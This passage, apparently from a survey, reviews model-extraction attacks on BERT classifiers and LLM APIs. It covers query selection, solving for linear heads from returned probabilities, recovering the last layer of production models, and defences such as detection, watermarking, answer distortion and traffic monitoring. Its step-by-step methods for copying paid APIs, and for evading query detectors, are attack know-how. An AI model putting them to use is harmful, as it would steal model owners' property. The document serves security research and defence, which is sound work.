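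Dai and colleagues choose their queries before contacting the victim. Their method, MeaeQ, first runs every sentence in WikiText-103 through a public language model already trained on MNLI. The model estimates the probability that the sentence entails a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review", and MeaeQ keeps only sentences with a probability of at least 95%. It then groups these into as many clusters as there are queries to send and picks the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster, so that the queries don't repeat one another.

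The table gives agreement with the victim, averaged over ten runs. All models are BERT-base, and the attacker sees only hard labels.

| Victim's task | Queries | Random Wikipedia sentences | Active learning | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| IMDB reviews | 120 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
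| IMDB reviews | 320 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| AG News topics | 360 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| AG News topics | 960 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

The largest gain is on hate speech, where random Wikipedia sentences drew answers mostly of one class. Filtering finds sentences about antisemitism and racism, which produce more answers of the rarer class. Active learning eventually finds useful sentences too, but needs several hundred queries to catch up because the early copies are too poor to guide the search. The gains on AG News are small, probably because much of Wikipedia already reads like news.

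Filtering also makes the results more consistent. With 536 queries on SST-2, the standard deviation across runs was 8.0 points for random sentences and 1.5 for MeaeQ. The clustering step matters less as the budget grows, because the attacker then sends most of the filtered sentences anyway.

Random words become useful only in large numbers. The poor results Dai and colleagues had with them fit the SST-2 curve above, where the RANDOM copy scored only 75.9% even with 6,735 queries.

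Dai and colleagues also tested real film reviews as queries on IMDB. With 120 reviews from IMDB's training set, the copy agreed with the victim on 75.5% of test inputs, compared with 66.8% for 800 random Wikipedia sentences. One real review was therefore worth more than six random sentences. With MeaeQ, 320 filtered sentences gave 79.9%, about the same as 200 real reviews (80.0%), so one real review was worth between one and two filtered sentences. These figures are averages, and individual runs differed by several points, but filtering clearly recovers much of the advantage of real data without requiring the attacker to have any.

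The approach also worked on ChatGPT, which is not a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Dai and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to detect hate speech and sent it about 1,531 sentences. In the best of ten runs, a RoBERTa-large copy matched ChatGPT's labels on 85.4% of test inputs when MeaeQ chose the sentences, and on 59.8% when they were random.

### Queries written by language models

An attacker can now also ask a language model to write realistic inputs. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write texts for each class of the victim's task. They sent these to the victim and discarded any that the victim did not assign to the requested class. They then added noisy variations close to the point where the victim's answer changed, and removed outliers. For comparison, they trained a second copy with the victim's architecture and real training data.

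| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Copy from GPT-4's texts | Copy from real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News topics | 95.5 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| IMDB reviews | 86.7 | 80.6 | 85.5 |

Using GPT-4's texts instead of real data lowered the attacker's score by 3.2 points on BBC News and 4.9 on IMDB. The copies agreed with their victims on 87.7% and 86.7% of test inputs, respectively. GPT-4's training data may have included both datasets, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, so a task based on private text could be harder. The attack also needs more queries than the size of its final training set suggests, because the discarded texts use up queries too.

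Filtering also changes what the copy learns from the victim. An unaltered text survives only if the victim gives it the label that the attacker asked GPT-4 to write for. For ordinary tasks such as sorting news, much of the copy's knowledge may therefore come from GPT-4. The victim matters more when its classes follow private rules that a general language model wouldn't know, but discarding every disagreement removes the answers that would reveal those rules.

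More queries don't always help when the victim is a chat model. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) copied Llama-3.3-70B into the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, running four attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries each. With more queries, the copy's accuracy on test questions stayed level for one attack, rose slightly for another and fell for the other two. One of those two, QEDKS, generates its own queries from templates and follow-up questions. At 1,000 queries, its copy scored 59.1% on average, compared with 61.1% for simple training on answers to a fixed set of questions, although the QEDKS copy's wording was slightly closer to the victim's.

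These curves look very different from BERT's, probably because the smaller Llama could already answer such questions before the attack. A BERT copy starts with an untrained head and has to learn the whole task from the victim's answers, so it gains far more from its first few thousand queries.

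## How few queries are enough when the backbone is known exactly?

The attackers in the previous section trained their copies on the victim's answers. If the victim's owner left the backbone frozen, an attacker who knows which public model it is can skip the training. Running a text through the public model gives the exact vector that enters the victim's head, so the only unknown is a small linear formula. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) solved for that formula directly in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. They call the setting "grey-box" because the attacker can see the public part of the model but not the private part.

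### Turning answers into equations

The head takes a vector y of n numbers (768 for BERT-base) and computes a raw score for each class i:

zᵢ = aᵢ · y + bᵢ,

where aᵢ is the row of weights for that class and bᵢ is a constant. For all classes together, z = Ay + b. Suppose first that the service returns the raw scores. The attacker knows y and zᵢ, so each answer is a linear equation with n + 1 unknowns: the n weights in aᵢ and the constant bᵢ. After n + 1 queries there are as many equations as unknowns. The same queries serve every class, because each answer contains a score for each class, so a head with ten classes needs no more queries than a head with two.

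The equations have a single solution only if none of them repeats what the others already imply. To make this precise, put a 1 in front of each vector y, to go with the constant, and set the results side by side as the columns of a table Y. If Z is the table of scores that the victim returned, then

(b, A) Y = Z, and so (b, A) = Z Y⁻¹.

The inverse exists when the n + 1 columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Fewer than n + 1 queries can't be enough, because with only n there is always a nonzero row of weights and a constant that give zero on every queried vector. The attacker could add these to a solution and still match every answer, but this would change the predictions on other texts.

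In earlier algebraic attacks on small networks, the attacker chose the inputs to the layer being recovered, changed one input number at a time, and read off a column of weights from the change in the scores. Against BERT, the attacker would have to invert the backbone to find a text that produces a prescribed vector. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that the attacker only needs to know the vectors, provided they are varied enough. They proved that vectors drawn uniformly at random from a cube are linearly independent with probability 1. BERT's vectors aren't uniformly random, but they were varied enough in the experiments.

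Most services return probabilities instead of raw scores. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The last term is unknown, but it is the same for every class, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts the first class from each of the others:

log pᵢ − log p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁) · y + (bᵢ − b₁).

This is again a linear equation with n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 independent queries determine the differences between the rows, but not the rows themselves. Adding the same weights and the same constant to every row shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The attacker can therefore set the first row to zero and use the differences as the other rows. The resulting head gives the victim's probabilities on every input.

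A frozen BERT with a linear head is a logistic regression on the 768 numbers BERT outputs. Tramèr and colleagues showed that n + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient to copy a two-class logistic regression with n inputs. They copied a series of small models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs, so the size of the victim's training set has no effect.

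### An example with three queries

In a small hypothetical example, the backbone produces vectors of two numbers and the sentiment head has two classes. The victim's secret weights are (1, −1) with constant 0.5 for negative, and (3, 0) with constant −0.5 for positive. The attacker sends three texts to find the differences between the two classes' weights (w₁ and w₂) and constants (c).

| Vector from the public backbone | Victim's answer, positive | log(positive ÷ negative) | Equation |
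|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 88.1% | 2 | w₁ + w₂ + c = 2 |
| (0, 2) | 73.1% | 1 | 2w₂ + c = 1 |
| (1, −1) | 50.0% | 0 | w₁ − w₂ + c = 0 |

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives 2w₂ = 2, so w₂ = 1. The second equation then gives c = −1, and the third gives w₁ = 2. The attacker's head therefore has all zeros in its negative row, and weights (2, 1) and constant −1 in its positive row. None of these positive-row numbers appears in the victim's positive row, but the two heads behave identically. For a new text with vector (0.5, 0.5), the victim's scores are 0.5 and 1.0, the attacker's are 0 and 0.5, and both heads return 62.2% positive.

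If the third vector had been (2, 0), the attack would have failed. The vector (1, 1) lies halfway between (0, 2) and (2, 0), so its log ratio must be the average of theirs. The attacker could have predicted the third answer, 3, from the first two, so the equations would have had infinitely many solutions.

The method requires the API to return probabilities. From a hard label, the attacker learns only whether a log ratio is above or below zero, which gives an inequality instead of an equation. The hard-label tests from 2019 showed that copying the model by training depends much less on having probabilities.

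Probabilities also have to be fairly precise. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, bounds the damage from imprecise answers. If each log ratio is off by at most η, the recovered row of weights is off by at most

‖Φ⁻¹‖ · √n · η,

where Φ is the table of query vectors and ‖Φ⁻¹‖ is large when those vectors are nearly dependent. In an experiment with a frozen public image network, Yao recovered a three-class head from 2,048 queries with an error in the scores of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. But a small rounding error in a probability can be a large error in the log ratio if the victim is very confident. Answers of 99.95% and 99.99% correspond to log ratios of 7.6 and 9.2, and a service that rounds both to 100% gives the attacker no usable equation.

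### Perfect copies of weak classifiers

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the method on SST-2 and MNLI with BERT-base and BERT-small, which has 4 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The queries were real inputs from each task, mostly from its official test set, which the victim had not seen in training. The attacker's copy combined the public BERT model with the recovered head. All scores are percentages, and agreement is measured on the task's validation data.

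| Task and base | Frozen victim's accuracy | Queries | Agreement | Fine-tuned victim's accuracy | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 75 | 769 | 100 | 91 | 1,821 | 83 |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 70 | 513 | 100 | 87 | 1,821 | 79 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 43 | 1,536 | 100 | 83 | 3,456 | 44 |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 45 | 1,024 | 100 | 77 | 3,584 | 44 |

With a frozen backbone, the copy gave the victim's answer on every validation input. This took exactly n + 1 queries on SST-2. On MNLI, the number of queries was twice the length of the vector, although n + 1 would be enough in theory. (The paper's table swaps the two frozen MNLI counts, but its text gives 1,536 for BERT-base.) Because computers store numbers with limited precision, solving a system with no spare equations can be unstable. The attacker therefore collects extra answers and takes the least-squares solution,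 which has the smallest total squared error over all the equations.

At Google's prices for sentiment analysis, 769 short texts would cost at most 77 cents, compared with $62 for the original attack on SST-2.

The frozen victims are hardly worth copying, though. Fine-tuning the backbone raises BERT-base's accuracy from 75% to 91% on SST-2 and from 43%, only ten points better than guessing, to 83% on MNLI. An owner who freezes BERT and adds one linear layer therefore loses a lot of accuracy and also makes the service trivial to copy.

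The training recipe probably exaggerates this loss. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained every head for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is normal for fine-tuning a whole BERT but very low for training a new linear layer alone. Their results suggest that the frozen victims were undertrained. When SST-2 victims had fine-tuned backbones, some copies reached 79% accuracy using only the public BERT with a linear head, so a better head existed for the frozen model than the one the owner's training found.

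Freezing can also work well with other models, such as the vision transformers, or with larger heads, such as the recurrent network Devlin and colleagues put on top of frozen BERT. A recurrent head isn't linear, so an attacker would have to fit it numerically instead of solving linear equations.

### What fine-tuning does to the equations

When the owner fine-tunes the backbone, the victim's vector for a text x is no longer the public vector y. It is y + δ(x), where δ(x) is the change that fine-tuning made for that text. The raw scores become

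z = A(y + δ(x)) + b = Ay + b + Aδ(x).

The attacker can't compute the last term. Solving the equations as if it were zero gives the linear head that best fits the victim's outputs using the public vectors, rather than the victim's own head.

The error grows with the amount of fine-tuning. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues varied the backbone's learning rate from zero to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and kept the head's fixed. As the backbone's rate rose, the victim became more accurate, but agreement between the copy and the victim fell from 100%. The copy's accuracy rose slightly at first, because it learned from a more accurate victim, and then fell as the public vectors became a worse approximation of the private ones.

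At the full learning rate, the SST-2 copy agreed with the victim on 83% of inputs, but the MNLI copy agreed on only 44%. Increasing the number of queries beyond about twice the vector length helped little, as expected, because the error is systematic and doesn't average out. The copy is limited to what a linear head can do with the public vectors, which seems to be very little on MNLI. Fine-tuning improved BERT-base by 40 points on MNLI and 16 on SST-2, so much more of the MNLI victim's performance depends on the changes to its backbone.

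Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compare 1,821 queries with the 67,349 in the attack by Krishna and colleagues. The flat curves in the previous section showed that the latter attack doesn't need that many queries on SST-2. In later experiments by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, a BERT-base copy trained on 1,536 Wikipedia sentences reached 91.6% agreement with a similar fine-tuned victim, while the algebraic attack reached 81% with the same number of real film-review sentences. Against a fine-tuned victim, the algebraic attack on its own therefore doesn't reduce the number of queries needed for this task.

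### Random queries lose their value

If the backbone is frozen, the choice of queries shouldn't matter, because any set of independent vectors leads to the same head, whether the texts are film reviews or random strings. After fine-tuning, the choice matters a lot. The next table shows the agreement between the copy and a fully fine-tuned victim, using 1,536 queries for BERT-base and 1,024 for BERT-small. The random queries were nonsensical strings of varying length, or pairs of them for MNLI.

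| Victim | Real queries, tested on real inputs | Real queries, tested on random inputs | Random queries, tested on real inputs | Random queries, tested on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 81 | 89 | 63 | 90 |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 74 | 76 | 67 | 86 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 41 | 21 | 36 | 74 |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 48 | 39 | 33 | 88 |

On SST-2 with BERT-base, copies made from random strings matched the victim on 90% of other random strings but only 63% of real sentences. The least-squares solution compensates for δ(x) as closely as possible on the queries used to fit it, and fine-tuning moved the vectors of nonsense differently from those of real text. On MNLI, copies made from random pairs did barely better than guessing on real inputs, or no better. Their high agreement with the victim on random pairs may mean little if the victim gives most nonsense the same label.

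Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues conclude that copies made from real queries agree with the victim about equally on both kinds of input. This is true of BERT-small on SST-2, but agreement for the MNLI copy of BERT-base falls from 41% to 21%.

Random words worked much better in the 2019 attack than in the algebraic attack, which leaves the backbone unchanged. The 2019 attack used more queries and retrained the backbone, so the copy could also learn features useful for real sentences.

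### Combining training with algebra

The hybrid attack first makes a copy by training and then solves for a new head. It has two steps:

1. The attacker fine-tunes the public backbone on the victim's probabilities, as in the attack by Krishna and colleagues. This produces a copy with its own backbone and head.
2. The attacker discards the new head but keeps the backbone, runs the same queries through it, and solves the equations for a head, using these vectors in place of the public ones.

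The trained backbone should be closer to the victim's than the public one, so the leftover error in the equations should be smaller. The second step reuses the answers from the first, so it needs no extra queries and very little computing.

The second head is better even though both heads come from the same answers. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues explain that the two methods optimize different things. Training minimizes cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, while the algebraic step fits the log ratios directly. Cross-entropy also barely changes between an answer of 99% and one of 99.9%, but the log ratios for these are 4.6 and 6.9, so the algebraic step uses information that has little effect on training.

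The experiment covered three tasks and six backbones, and the attacker always had the same public model as the victim. DistilBERT is a compressed BERT, and ALBERT is a variant that reuses one set of weights in all its layers. The WIKI generator produced a tenth as many queries as there were training examples: 6,734 for SST-2, 39,270 for MNLI and 12,000 for AG News. Each cell gives the accuracy of the victim, the trained copy and the hybrid copy.

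| Backbone | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 87.5 / 81.5 / 82.7 | 77.7 / 60.7 / 62.3 | 93.9 / 89.9 / 90.1 |
| DistilBERT | 90.9 / 87.6 / 87.7 | 81.2 / 61.3 / 64.3 | 95.1 / 90.8 / 90.9 |
| BERT-base | 92.4 / 88.5 / 88.6 | 84.6 / 70.6 / 70.2 | 95.5 / 89.7 / 90.5 |
| ALBERT-base | 92.5 / 88.1 / 89.4 | 84.9 / 40.6 / 40.7 | 94.8 / 86.4 / 86.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.0 / 91.4 / 91.4 | 88.1 / 69.5 / 70.9 | 94.8 / 90.2 / 90.7 |
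| XLNet-base | 94.4 / 91.1 / 91.4 | 87.1 / 70.9 / 72.9 | 95.1 / 90.6 / 90.9 |

The hybrid copy was more accurate in 16 of the 18 cases, tied in one and was slightly worse in one. The average gain was 0.7 points, and the largest was 3.0, for DistilBERT on MNLI. Agreement also rose by 0.7 points on average, though it fell in three cases. Many of these differences are smaller than the chance variation expected between training runs, but their direction is consistent enough to suggest a real, small benefit. The trained copies are also another replication of the 2019 attack. On SST-2 and MNLI, the trained BERT-base copies scored within three points of Krishna and colleagues' BERT-large copies at the same share of queries.

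With fewer queries, the second step often makes the copy less accurate. When the number of queries was only twice the vector length, the hybrid copy was less accurate than the trained one in 10 of 18 cases, and accuracy for RoBERTa on AG News fell from 90.1% to 81.1%. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suggest that the trained backbone was still too far from the victim's. With this few queries, the solver also has only about two equations for each unknown, so it can fit the errors along with the signal.

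### When the right backbone isn't enough

In the same experiments, the attacker started from the victim's exact public model but learned almost nothing on MNLI from 1,536 queries (1,024 for BERT-small) with any of the six backbones. The trained copies scored 32.0% to 37.5% and the hybrid ones 33.0% to 36.6%, while guessing gives about 33%. With the same numbers of queries, the trained copies scored 76% to 90% on SST-2 and 85% to 90% on AG News.

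Raising the number of MNLI queries to 39,270 brought five of the six trained copies to between 60.7% and 70.9%. The ALBERT copy stayed at 40.6%, although its victim scored 84.9%, and solving for a new head added only 0.1 points. The reason isn't clear, but ALBERT's copies did reasonably well on the other two tasks, so the model can learn from Wikipedia queries. The MNLI training run may have gone badly, which would be easy to check by repeating it with other random seeds.

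These failures occurred because the attacker had to reproduce both the small head and the owner's changes to the backbone, which aren't in the public weights. When the backbone is frozen, only the head is private. On MNLI, the classifier is useful because of the backbone changes, and about 1,500 altered Wikipedia sentences weren't enough to recover them.

### Language models with an unknown backbone

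Researchers have also recovered the last layer of large language models without knowing the backbone at all. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, note that part of their method is "quite similar" to that of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. This layer multiplies a hidden vector of length h by a matrix W to give one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, with about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4.

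Every list of scores is W times some vector of length h, so all the lists lie in a space of only h dimensions. The attacker can find the hidden size h by sending more than h random prompts and counting the independent directions in the answers. Carlini and colleagues found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models, and OpenAI confirmed them. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), a concurrent paper, used the same property to estimate a hidden size of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

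The answers also reveal W, though only up to an unknown h × h matrix G. If the hidden vector is y, then

(WG)(G⁻¹y) = Wy,

so a model with last layer WG and hidden vector G⁻¹y returns exactly the same scores. With a frozen BERT, the attacker knows y, and this ambiguity doesn't arise. Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrices of ada and babbage in this form for $4 and $12, and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. Because the rest of the model stays unknown, the recovered layer can't answer any prompts, whereas the 769 numbers recovered from a frozen sentiment classifier complete a working copy.

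The two methods also suit different models. Counting dimensions requires more outputs than hidden dimensions, so it doesn't work on a BERT sentiment classifier, which has 2 outputs and 768 hidden dimensions.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how an attacker can reduce the unknown matrix G to a rotation. Language models normally rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. The attacker reduces G by fitting this ellipsoid to the model's outputs. No set of outputs can reveal the remaining rotation, because rotating the sphere leaves every output unchanged.

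Even this partial improvement is impractical for large models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the number of answers needed grows with the square of h, and the computing time with its sixth power. The answers alone would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. By their rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipsoid of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years.

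Recovering deeper layers of the network is harder still. In Khilar's small example, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) recovered much of the structure of inner layers in small vision transformers, using 8,193 queries. But the attacker fed chosen vectors straight into the layer and read its raw output, which someone who can only send text to an API can't do.

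## Can the model's owner detect or blunt the attack?

The owner of a text service sees every query and decides what the API returns. Withholding the probabilities does little to stop the attack, since copies trained on labels alone were almost as accurate. Krishna and colleagues tested other defences on their own attack: detecting the fake queries, refusing to answer them, and planting wrong answers that would later identify a copy. They concluded that attackers can weaken any of these defences by adapting to it.

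### Detecting fake queries

The owner can run a second classifier alongside the victim to detect fake queries. When it labels a query fake, the API returns a random answer, which is useless for training the copy. Krishna and colleagues trained one detector for MNLI and another for SQuAD, using the original training and development examples as real queries and WIKI queries as fake ones. Each detector took as input the victim's final-layer vectors and the raw scores that go into the softmax.

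The table shows the percentage of queries that each detector classified correctly. In the last column, the fake queries are real inputs with their words shuffled.

| Task | Detector's input | WIKI | RANDOM | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Vectors and scores | 99.3 | 99.1 | 87.4 |
| MNLI | Scores only | 90.7 | 91.2 | 82.3 |
| SQuAD | Vectors and scores | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| SQuAD | Scores only | 81.5 | 84.7 | 82.0 |

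The detectors recognized nearly all RANDOM queries, even though their training data contained none. Detectors that use only the victim's scores work much less well, because the victim is often as confident about nonsense as about real text. Shafran and colleagues' misleading answers failed for the same reason. Shuffled MNLI pairs are the hardest to detect, probably because their words and topics match those of real pairs.

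Even a small error rate can affect many customers. Suppose a detector misclassifies 1.2% of real queries and 1.2% of fake ones, and one query in a thousand is fake. Out of 100,000 queries, it would catch about 99 of the 100 fakes, but about 1,200 real queries would also get random answers. Krishna and colleagues don't report the error rate for real queries separately, so the actual number could be higher or lower.

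Customers who send unusual text would probably be wrongly flagged most often. The MNLI detector learned to label MNLI examples as real and garbled Wikipedia text as fake, and nobody tested it on, say, a law firm's contracts. Krishna and colleagues recommend the defence only for tasks where attackers can't easily collect real inputs, since a detector of nonsense is little help against an attacker who sends ordinary text. They measured how well the detectors work but didn't try to train a copy of a model protected by one.

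### Letting the model decline to answer

The owner can also train the victim model to reject unanswerable questions. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0, which includes such questions. The model returned "no answer" for 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries, so copies trained on its responses saw few actual answers.

| Model | Questions with an answer | Questions without one | Overall |
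|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| WIKI copy | 67.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| RANDOM copy | 26.6 | 70.9 | 48.8 |

The RANDOM copy is useless. About half the questions have no answer, so a program that always returned "no answer" would score about 50 overall. The WIKI copy still has some value, since on questions that have an answer it keeps 82% of the victim's score, compared with 95% on the original SQuAD. It evidently learned a good deal from the one WIKI query in five that received an answer.

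Honest users lose little when the service declines a question that has no answer. But the victim that can decline scores only 82.1 on answerable questions, compared with 90.6 for the victim trained on the original SQuAD, probably in part because it declines some good questions. The defence is also harder to apply to a sentiment classifier, which has no natural "no answer" class. The owner would have to add one and find training examples for it, which Krishna and colleagues didn't try.

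### Planting wrong answers

In watermarking, the API deliberately gives wrong answers to a few randomly chosen queries and records both the queries and the answers. Large networks tend to memorize odd examples in their training data, so if a suspicious model later gives the same wrong answers to those queries, the owner has evidence that someone trained it on the API's output.

Krishna and colleagues watermarked 0.1% of the WIKI queries. On MNLI, they rearranged the three probabilities so that a different class had the highest one. On SQuAD, they returned a single word that had little or no overlap with the real answer. The last column shows how often the copy repeated the watermarked answer exactly.

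| Task | Copy | Passes over the data | Score on real inputs | Planted answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | No watermark | 3 | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| MNLI | Watermarked | 3 | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| MNLI | Watermarked | 10 | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| SQuAD | No watermark | 3 | 86.2 F1 | 0.0% |
| SQuAD | Watermarked | 3 | 86.3 F1 | 5.7% |
| SQuAD | Watermarked | 10 | 84.8 F1 | 74.7% |

The 2.8% comes from a copy trained on the victim's true answers to those same queries, so it is not a fair baseline for an innocent competitor. A separately developed model might classify nonsense more or less at random and so match a third of the planted MNLI labels. Matching 52.8% of roughly 390 planted labels is still far more than chance would produce. On SQuAD, 5.7% is only about five answers out of 87, but an innocent model would be very unlikely to pick even a few of the same arbitrary words. The evidence is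 much stronger after ten training passes, but the attacker decides how long to train.

One wrong answer in a thousand matters little on MNLI, where the victim already gets 14.2% of real pairs wrong. It could matter more to a customer who acts on single answers, such as a clinic screening medical notes. The larger limitation is that watermarking doesn't prevent extraction, as the scores on real inputs show. It helps only after the theft, and only if the owner can query the suspicious model, so it can't expose a copy the attacker keeps private.

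Proving theft has been harder for text generators. Some newer watermarks give generated text a faint statistical pattern that a copy should inherit. Liu and colleagues tested three of these watermarks on copies of a Qwen model, in the same benchmark where they copied Llama models. One often left no detectable signal in the copy, and another sometimes moved the detector's score in the wrong direction. These failures don't directly apply to the BERT watermark, because it relies on memorized answers to particular queries.

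### Distorting the answers

An owner can also alter many answers slightly to try to spoil the copy's training data. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) tested this in *Model Privacy* on a classifier that detects toxic comments. Their attacker combined a public sentence-embedding version of BERT with a small network on top. Without any defence, the attacker could build a copy with 90% of the victim's performance from 1,000 comments in the victim's own dataset, or about 5,000 from a different dataset.

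Randomly distorting the model's outputs barely reduced how well the copy learned, because independent errors tend to average out. One defence sometimes shuffled the class probabilities, and another made confident answers less confident without changing the winning class.

Wang, Yang and Ding's own defence, Misleading Shift, pushes every answer towards the class that is most common among the queries:

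p̃ = softmax(log p + δc),

where p is the victim's list of probabilities, c is 1 for the most common class and 0 for the others, and δ sets the strength of the push. Suppose most comments are normal and δ = 2. A comment that the victim rates 95% toxic comes back as 72% toxic, and one that it rates 60% toxic comes back as 17%. All the errors point the same way, so more queries don't remove them. The copies ended up labelling nearly everything as normal, with F1 scores close to zero.

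Wang, Yang and Ding proved a similar difference between two defences for a simple linear classifier that returns hard labels. If the owner flips each label independently with a fixed probability below one half, the copy's error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, which is as fast as with no defence. If the owner instead shifts the classifier's boundary so that a share U of the answers changes, the copy's error stays at around U however many queries the attacker sends.

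But honest customers receive the shifted answers too. Wang, Yang and Ding measure the harm to them as an average over all answers. When most comments are normal, this average can stay low even if the service misses many toxic ones. A copy that reproduces the shifted answers also reproduces the service customers pay for. The owner could shift the answers only for suspicious accounts, but it would first have to identify them. In their systematic survey, Zhao and colleagues call the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful a critical problem for existing defences.

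Services that return only labels leave even less room for distortion, because every changed label is a wrong answer. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tested one defence that alters the input before classification and one that alters the output. In most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%. Some of the queries came from a diffusion model, a type of generator used mainly for images, so the result may not hold exactly for text.

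They also mention a more drastic defense: training the victim from scratch instead of starting from a public pretrained model. For text, this could harm the owner more than the theft would, because the resulting model might be worse than the copy an attacker could have made of a pretrained one. QANet, which did not use a pretrained language model, scored lower than the WIKI copy of BERT even though it was trained on the real SQuAD data.

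Much of the newest work on distorting answers doesn't apply to classifiers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomness in how a text generator chooses its words. The method makes different accounts share the same random numbers when they ask similar questions. Each customer still gets normal answers, but someone who collects answers through many accounts gets less variety. On school mathematics problems, a small Llama model improved from 43.6% to 73.4% after training on ordinary answers, but only to 62.7% after training on answers generated with shared random numbers. A BERT classifier normally makes no random choices when it answers, so the method can't be used to protect it.

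### Watching the traffic

Monitoring looks for unusual patterns across many queries without changing the model's answers. Early detectors of this kind were designed for images and work badly on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied one of these, PRADA, which checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow a normal distribution. It flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users.

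Their own detector converts each query into a vector with a public sentence encoder, then compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with past traffic. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If both sets contain the same mix of texts, the three terms roughly cancel. If the window contains many queries of a different kind, the last average falls and the total rises. The owner sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of past traffic with one another, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

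Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on RANDOM and WIKI queries for all four tasks from 2019, using real inputs from each dataset as the honest traffic. The table shows the percentage of windows in which the detector raised an alarm.

| Task | RANDOM, 5% of window | WIKI, 5% of window | RANDOM, 10% of window | WIKI, 10% of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.0 | 52.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MNLI | 65.3 | 11.3 | 100 | 100 |
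| SQuAD | 86.0 | 4.0 | 100 | 60.7 |
| BoolQ | 90.7 | 4.0 | 100 | 51.3 |

The detector caught every attack when extraction queries made up at least a quarter of the window. It raised false alarms in at most 0.7% of windows without extraction queries. WIKI queries, which make better copies, are also harder to detect. Liu, Guo and Dong tested evasion in only one case, an attack on SST-2. When the attacker adapted the queries to the detector, the copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 67%, and the detector still caught every attack that made up at least 10% of the traffic.

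A working service would probably have a higher false-alarm rate. Liu, Guo and Dong drew both the past and the incoming honest traffic at random from the same dataset, whereas real customers' interests change from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on real chatbot conversations, and a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks gave them in 11.6%.

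Khilar's own detector kept false alarms to about 2% and caught simple attacks spread over many accounts in 86% to 100% of weeks. But it raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when honest users were testing the chatbot on a public set of mathematics questions. Khilar found no usable detector when the attacker's accounts were 2.5% or less of the total.

Part of this limit is mathematical and applies equally to text classifiers. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some honest group sends queries that look exactly like the attack. A detector that sees only queries must react to both in the same way. If it catches the attack with probability d, it also raises a false alarm in at least πd of all weeks. Keeping false alarms below a rate α therefore requires

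d ≤ α/π.

A company that tests a sentiment service on a public set of film reviews before buying it could easily send queries that the detector can't distinguish from the attack. If such a customer appears in one week out of ten and the owner tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the detector can catch the attack at most 10% of the time.

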